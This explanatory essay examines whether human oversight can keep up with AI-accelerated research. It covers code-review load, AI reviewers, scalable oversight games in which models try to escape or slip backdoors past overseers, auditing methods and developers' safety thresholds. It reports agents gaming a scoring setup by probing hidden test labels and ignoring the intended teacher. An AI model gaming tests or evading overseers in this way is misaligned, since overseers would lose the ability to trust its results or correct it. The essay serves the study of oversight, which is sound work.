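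The exception in the AI Act may leave room for this, since a provider can determine changes in performance in advance. CERRE stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, and suggests that regulators add performance thresholds and examples of what does and does not count as substantial. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* confirms that the Commission must issue guidelines on the subject. Those guidelines will largely determine how broad an acceptable plan can be.

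Limits of this kind protect only what people thought to measure, and they are expensive to enforce. Testing one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing a single version on 3,000 tasks would cost $17,500, while the entire run that produced 80 agents cost about $22,000. A developer could test only the version it meant to release, but the loop would then choose among the others on much weaker evidence.

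Neither scheme fits a general-purpose agent well. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. It adds that an agent with access to a company's records might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, such as screening job applicants. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, though not tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore run a self-improvement loop for months before these rules applied to the result.

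An article in the National Law Review proposes that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. This rule does not depend on predicting the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, so under this rule a person would have had to approve almost six a day.

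## Whether human review can keep up

A person could probably approve six agents a day. How useful the approvals are depends on whether the person has time to read each change and can tell a good one from a bad one. AI systems make both more difficult because they produce more work, and some of it is harder to judge.

### Eight times as much code

In May 2026 Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company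 believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but notes that some colleagues disagree.

The caveat about lines of code matters less for review, since reviewers have to read all of a long program even if it does no more than a short one. Suppose the engineers at a firm each spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code. If everyone merges eight times as much and nobody reads faster, review will take each engineer 40 hours a week, a full working week. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If checking the fixes properly took a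 tenth as long as writing them by hand, it would take nearly five months.

### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it merges. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

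| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company had also grown, so for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that drew a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers grew by only half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Careful review seems to have grown with the number of reviewers, and hardly at all with the amount of code.

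The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other harms, because these measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The comments that people stopped writing may never have prevented many reversals, or the AI reviewer may have made up for them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

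The researchers conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. They advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. They studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. They also attribute only part of the doubling to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

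### Fewer comments per line

Something similar has happened in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. Human comments per line fell to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent on other changes. Some of those other changes probably involved AI too, since the researchers could detect only use that left a trace.

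People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI use at least once. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, the share was under 30 per cent, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. Review comments are only a rough measure of attention, because cleaner or more verbose code would also attract fewer comments per line.

Other studies differ on how much scrutiny AI-written changes receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to merge after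 the first human review. Differences in tasks could explain some of the disagreement, since open-source developers may give agents simpler jobs. Reviewers may also examine some AI-written changes closely and never open others, which an average would not show.

### AI systems as reviewers

Developers have responded by having AI systems do much of the review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it merges. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users.

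That result is useful because these bugs had got past some very good engineers, but Claude would still have missed about two-thirds of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms Claude would have raised, which matters because a reviewer that flags everything catches every bug. The company describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed, so the test mainly measures how well Claude finds people's errors, while most of the code it now has to review was written by Claude.

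OpenAI has a similar system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. They present automated review as one of several checks, alongside monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reports that the reviewer covers all of OpenAI's internal pull requests and that more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to it are positive. It works much better when it has access to the whole repository, not only the changed lines. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game it.

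The same Codex model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may share the writer's misunderstandings. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty are slips, and a fresh copy of the model catches 90 per cent of them. The other 40 come from misunderstandings the copy shares, and it catches only 10 per cent of those. One review leaves 6 slips and 36 misunderstandings, or 42 errors. A second review by another copy still leaves about 33, nearly all of them misunderstandings. If the second reviewer instead had a different background, and also missed 42 per cent of errors but was equally likely to miss either kind, about 18 would remain.

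The evidence on how far copies of a model share blind spots is mixed and mostly indirect. The models that Song and colleagues tested often gave their own answers full marks, but in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught results that its helpers had misreported. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on one research problem. Without separate starting directions, the copies soon converged on a few approaches. Copies that propose the same methods might also overlook the same faults, but the experiment did not test this. A developer could test it by collecting a model's errors and comparing how often that model and an unrelated one find them.

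### Judging work beyond one's own skill

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can judge the work. "Scalable oversight" is researchers' term for the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisor at most of the relevant skills. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

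People who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he now "barely" looks at raw code.

To study the problem before AI systems surpass people, researchers let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels some examples, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The question is whether the student merely copies its teacher or does better. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

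PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that scores 75 per cent has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that scores 58 per cent has a PGR of −0.1, because it did worse than its teacher.

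### Agents working on the problem

Anthropic used this measure in an experiment in April 2026. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers tuned four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of Claude agents reached 0.97. In the example above, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent.

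The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so selection probably explains part of their best result. But the method behind that result also worked fairly well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding without any changes. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

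When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure shows that success on small models is weak evidence about large ones. Such methods might still work at that scale, because the researchers tried only one idea and suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model.

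The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They say that, for now, they can understand and verify the agents' ideas in much less time than they would need to come up with them. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results.

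PGR is also of limited use to supervisors because calculating it requires the correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise a system that knows more than they do. They will have to choose a method by testing it on problems they can mark, and hope that it also works on problems they can't.

### Overseers and escape artists

In these experiments the strong model was not trying to deceive its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a model does try. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, acted as overseer and another, the Houdini, tried to defeat oversight. They used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating in each role. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, measured by ratings from the public website Chatbot Arena.

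They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself, which then checks the next, until the chain reaches the target. This resembles self-improvement in which each version approves its successor. The overseer must win at every link, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability because the Guard's role is easier, and suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, a single check has a 50 per cent chance of success. Splitting the gap into two equal steps, with a check at each, raises the chance to 76 per cent per check and 58 per cent overall. With four steps, each check succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the overall chance drops to 52 per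 cent because all four checks must succeed.

Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate for each game across a 400-point gap, using the best number of links:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
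| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not, so a developer could improve oversight by using a better judge. In Backdoor Code, the game most like code review, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers did better because they were more likely to write a fault that worked and still passed the program's tests, not because they hid their faults better.

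These percentages are poor forecasts for real developers because the games are simple, the models were instructed to misbehave, and acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The arithmetic of repeated checks applies more generally. Even a small risk of approving a bad version adds up over many versions, as it did for the agent that was 99 per cent sure of each rewrite. A developer that released versions twice as fast would reach any given level of cumulative risk in half the time.

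Later work seeks guarantees that don't depend on fitted curves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents act cautiously with statistical calibration, and aims at formal guarantees for agents that take many steps in a row. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading developer uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. Trębacz, however, describes OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, so whether such a case exists depends partly on how scalable oversight is defined.

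### From checking changes to checking the process

If people cannot read every change, they might check the process that produces and approves the changes. Anthropic expects people to move towards this kind of work, overseeing and validating a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code tool, says the company is at a stage where people manage agents by exception, stepping in only when something looks wrong.

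Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that this amounts to giving up oversight. She writes that the companies want more AI researchers than people have the attention to monitor, so people will end up reading AI systems' reports on other AI systems' work, and the next report will arrive before they have finished the last. Her objection is strong where these reports are the only evidence, but weaker if people can obtain evidence that the systems did not write or select.

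Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of research, then call in the people responsible at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, those people would explain, without AI help, how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody can fully do. If they failed, the developer would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the gap in understanding was closed.

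If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. If only one piece of work in 1,000 would fail, it takes about 2,300 audits to reach even a 90 per cent chance. Random audits can therefore reveal that staff have generally stopped understanding their work, but they will probably miss a single dangerous change. Nobody has tried the method at a leading developer yet. Even a team that can explain its design perfectly may also have chosen a bad one.

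Outsiders can also examine a developer's argument that its process is safe. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. In the original version of the review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen material that Anthropic had not published, which readers of the public report could not have checked.

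People can rely on checking the process only if they know how many faults the checks miss. A developer could estimate this by planting known faults among ordinary changes and counting how many its human and automated reviewers catch. If they caught all 300 planted faults, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 1 per cent of faults of that kind. Some of the planted faults should be the model's own past mistakes, because invented faults may not fall within the blind spots that author and reviewer share. A reviewing model might also recognise a planted fault as a test. Chan and colleagues, whose proposals Bodkin and colleagues discuss, suggest a harder version in which an AI system is told to sabotage research, to see whether the oversight used in production detects it.

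Planted faults cover only the kinds that someone thought to plant. People would therefore also need to read a random sample of accepted changes thoroughly, including changes that no person had reviewed, and record what they find. At the company that He and colleagues studied, such a sample could have shown whether the changes without human review contained more hidden defects than the others, which the count of reversals could not show.

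A factory inspector can infer the quality of tomorrow's bolts from today's because the machine stays the same. A self-improvement loop may change the process along with the product, by replacing the reviewing model, rewriting its instructions or altering the tests. After such a change, the developer has to measure again what share of errors the review catches, because the old figure came from a different process.

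Some changes deserve more of people's limited review time than others. A fault in a tool that reads spreadsheets will probably show up in use, and a programmer can replace the tool. A fault in an automated reviewer can let other faults through, and a fault in a successor's training data can pass into later versions. A developer that can read only one change in fifty would do better to read every change to the checks and the training data and sample the rest.

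## How self-improvement is measured and where limits are set

A developer that changes its review process has to remeasure what share of faults the reviews miss. But developers and outside evaluators mostly publish measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development. They make these by asking staff, counting code, rating who did the work and tracking benchmark scores over time. Several companies also define their limits on self-improvement partly by speed, so their strongest precautions can depend on an estimate of their own pace.

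### Asking the staff

The easiest method is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported change in the value of people's work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median change in speed was 3 times. METR expects the change in speed to overstate the change in value. For example, an analyst who draws charts three times as fast may produce twelve instead of four, even if colleagues need only five. Respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are this large.

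Anthropic's staff report much more. The median answer in the company's March 2026 poll was a fourfold gain in output. On one literal reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would do as well with no AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The post considers this very unlikely. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model put their gain at around 12 times in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

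People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which is not much of a problem at Anthropic.

A survey can also reassure people without good evidence. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and offered too few gradations. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based its view on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

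Surveys that ask engineers how much they gain from AI measure speed or output. An engineer who reports that either has doubled has presumably subtracted the hours spent fixing the AI's mistakes, but only the mistakes that someone noticed.

### From lines of code to research

Counting code avoids the problem of self-report. Kwa's calculation starts from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per contributor, and assumes that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

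output = √(code × other work).

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A different equation can give a similar result. Suppose code is nearly useless without more of the other work. Researchers would then write eight times as much code only if coding had become so fast, at least 23 times faster by Kwa's estimate, that they had plenty of time left for the other work. Their total output would still be nearly three times the old level.

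A possible fall in the value of each line of code matters more. In METR's experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times and the gain in output to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, which the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggests that code may be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it may have very low value. Under those assumptions, the same formula gives a gain of only about 1.6 times. Kwa estimates a gain of roughly 2.5 times but has no data from inside Anthropic that would rule out Rush's figure.

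Even a correct estimate of the increase in researchers' output would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If researchers' output rises 2.8 times and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. Doubling the pace would require output to rise about 3.5 times. This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that it was well short of doubling its pace, even though its researchers may already have doubled their output.

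None of these steps accounts for reliability. A faulty line counts as much as a correct one, and repairing a fault with a hundred new lines raises the total.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Based on ratings made by Claude models, Anthropic put that share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

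The index would be too high if the rater sometimes credited Claude with work that people led. Suppose Claude leads 18 per cent of the work, and the rater identifies all of it but also credits Claude with a tenth of the work that people lead. The index would then be 18 + 8, or 26 per cent. The February figure is some evidence against this error, because a rater that made it could not have produced a figure below 1 per cent. But this holds only if the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months. If a newer version did the later rating, part of the rise could come from the change of rater.

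Claude's share of projects can also grow without people handing over any work. If people lead 100 projects and Claude starts leading 35 small extra ones, Claude's share is 26 per cent, though people still lead 100. How much this distorts the index depends on how the index weights large and small pieces of work.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted on the AI blog thezvi, extrapolates the trend in Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of it was. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two research papers but judged their results badly, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

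The index comes closest of the instruments to measuring control, because it tracks how much of the loop people have given up. It does not record how often Claude-led work was wrong or how thoroughly supervisors checked it. Two companies could both have a reading of 26 per cent even if one examined every result and the other approved them unread.

### The slope of a benchmark index

A fourth method measures the models instead of the staff who produce them. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single score, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the score rose by 10 points a year before some date and by 19 points a year after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

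The ratio depends heavily on the rate in the earlier period. If an unlucky stretch held that rate down to 10 when the company's normal rate was 12, the true acceleration is about 1.6 times. The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the break, and a break chosen after looking at the chart tends to exaggerate the contrast. The choice of models matters too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR arrived at a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

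Individual tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

A rising benchmark score is some evidence about reliability, since a model that scores higher fails less often on tasks like those in the tests. But the ratio of two slopes leaves out how high the scores are and shows only how much the rate of improvement changed. A company whose models are still poor could therefore show the same acceleration as one whose models are excellent.

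### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough measurement so far and combines all these methods. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code counts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The Indian Express reported that the flow of information was fairly narrow and that Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

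METR's main statistical result is that the benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the index rises as much in twelve months as it previously did in nearly 23. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, contributed to the estimate.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the slopes. METR also considered the interviews and the internal data, and judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Over a year, Anthropic would make less than four months of extra progress at 1.3 times the earlier pace, and two years of extra progress at 3 times.

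METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the reasoning as partly a process of elimination. A hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

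If Anthropic's old pace is 100, its new pace is 190, and the causes simply add up, AI supplies 72 of the extra 90 and everything else supplies 18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 118, so AI has made it 190/118, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. At the top of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1. METR's central figures therefore support the claim that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before better than the claim that it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

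METR also found that people were still doing the most important work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" which suggested to METR that autonomous contributions could come soon.

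METR's estimate may be too high. The index relies on tasks that a program or a model can score, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended and the index has sometimes understated practical gains. METR's team disagreed about how to combine this evidence.

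### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

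Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, which gives two reasons for the redactions: the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster.

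The second reason is partly persuasive. An account of exactly which research tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, would be useful to every competitor. But the reason does not obviously apply to how often Claude's research results fail when people check them, because a developer could publish that error rate without explaining how it trains its models. METR's assessment was about pace and was not designed to measure errors, so readers learn little about errors from the unredacted parts.

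The assessment covers reliability only indirectly. Evidence about a model goes out of date as newer models replace it, so faster progress makes it go out of date sooner. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about 21 weeks' worth of progress during the 11 weeks METR spent on its study.

### The company's own estimates

Anthropic had been estimating its acceleration before METR arrived, and its figures moved a good deal within a few months.

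| Document | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| The private version of that report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

The September system card found no sustained doubling, and thezvi attributes to it an estimate of "at least 1.5". METR's figure of 1.9, from six weeks later, is consistent with that estimate, and METR had newer models to work with. But a reader of the card would have thought the company was further from a doubling than METR did.

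The two versions of the August report are more troubling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the public version described the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while the figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers would not have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

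In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The two judgements are compatible because a company can double its pace of research with models still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

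In its February report, Anthropic argued mainly that the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that research might speed up a great deal before full automation, and by August Anthropic was measuring the speedup. Readers of the reports still have to trust the company, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February case rested substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had not published.

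McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the weeks after METR's, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Anthropic gave part of the answer within days, when it told investors in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that more on the overall trends would follow soon. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

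### Whether the speedup feeds itself

A doubling in the pace of research can be a one-time gain or the start of compounding gains. Suppose that coding takes up half of all research time and AI cuts that time to zero. Research then goes twice as fast, but it can't speed up further until AI also shortens the other half of the work. An evaluator who measured the pace just after this change would find the same doubling as at the start of runaway self-improvement.

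For the gain to compound, each new model has to speed up research by more than the next improvement has grown harder. Suppose each model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and its successor takes *h* times as much research to build. The wait for each successor is then *h*/*s* times the one before. With a first wait of six months:

| | Second wait | Third wait | Fourth wait |
|---|---|---|---|
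| s = 1.5, h = 1.3 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |
| s = 1.3, h = 1.5 | 6.9 months | 8.0 months | 9.2 months |

AI speeds up research by a similar amount in both rows, but development as a whole accelerates only in the first. The surveys and code counts provide information about *s* but not *h*.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data or computing power that would suggest *h* was rising, and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. This evidence is limited because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in its final view. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

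The researchers who most closely follow how much AI speeds up progress have not predicted it well. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If specialists misjudge the pace by this much within a year, a safety plan that assumes a particular pace needs a wide margin.

### Where three developers draw the line

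OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy that sets levels of AI-driven research at which the company must take further precautions. The table gives the levels from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
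| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |
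| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Wider monitoring, security research, alignment assessments and reports open to outside review |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds far apart. A sustained pace of research 1.9 times the earlier one would be close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Two companies could therefore both report that they had not crossed their thresholds even if their research was moving at very different speeds.

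All three policies base their thresholds on speed or the ability to replace staff, not on how often a system fails or how many of its faults the company's checks catch. A developer whose AI made research 1.4 times faster would stay below every speed threshold even if its reviewers missed half of the serious faults, while a developer with excellent checks would cross Anthropic's threshold if it doubled its pace.

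Basing thresholds on the speed of self-improvement is sensible for two reasons. Speed is a property of the whole process, so it can serve as a warning even when nobody knows which change will go wrong. It is also easier to define than reliability, which would need a list of acceptable failures and an agreed way of counting them. However, crossing a threshold is only a reason to examine a system's reliability more closely, and doesn't indicate what that examination will find.

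### Crossing a threshold in advance

Under Anthropic's policy, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate. According to Zinner, the pace must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

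The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It did the latter, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The filing therefore does not conflict with the Mythos 5.2 system card, which assesses one particular model. The card says that this model does not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain, and does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

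Waiting for an observed doubling would have been the worse rule, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it amended the passage to say that this had already happened.

Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing. The filing does not specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when. On the day METR published, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The determination was therefore hardly premature, but Anthropic still judged its own pace by its own forecasts.

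Anthropic plans several measures for reliability and control at this stage. Under the name "eyes on everything", it aims to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which examine models' internal workings and put the models through adversarial tests. Finally, it wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

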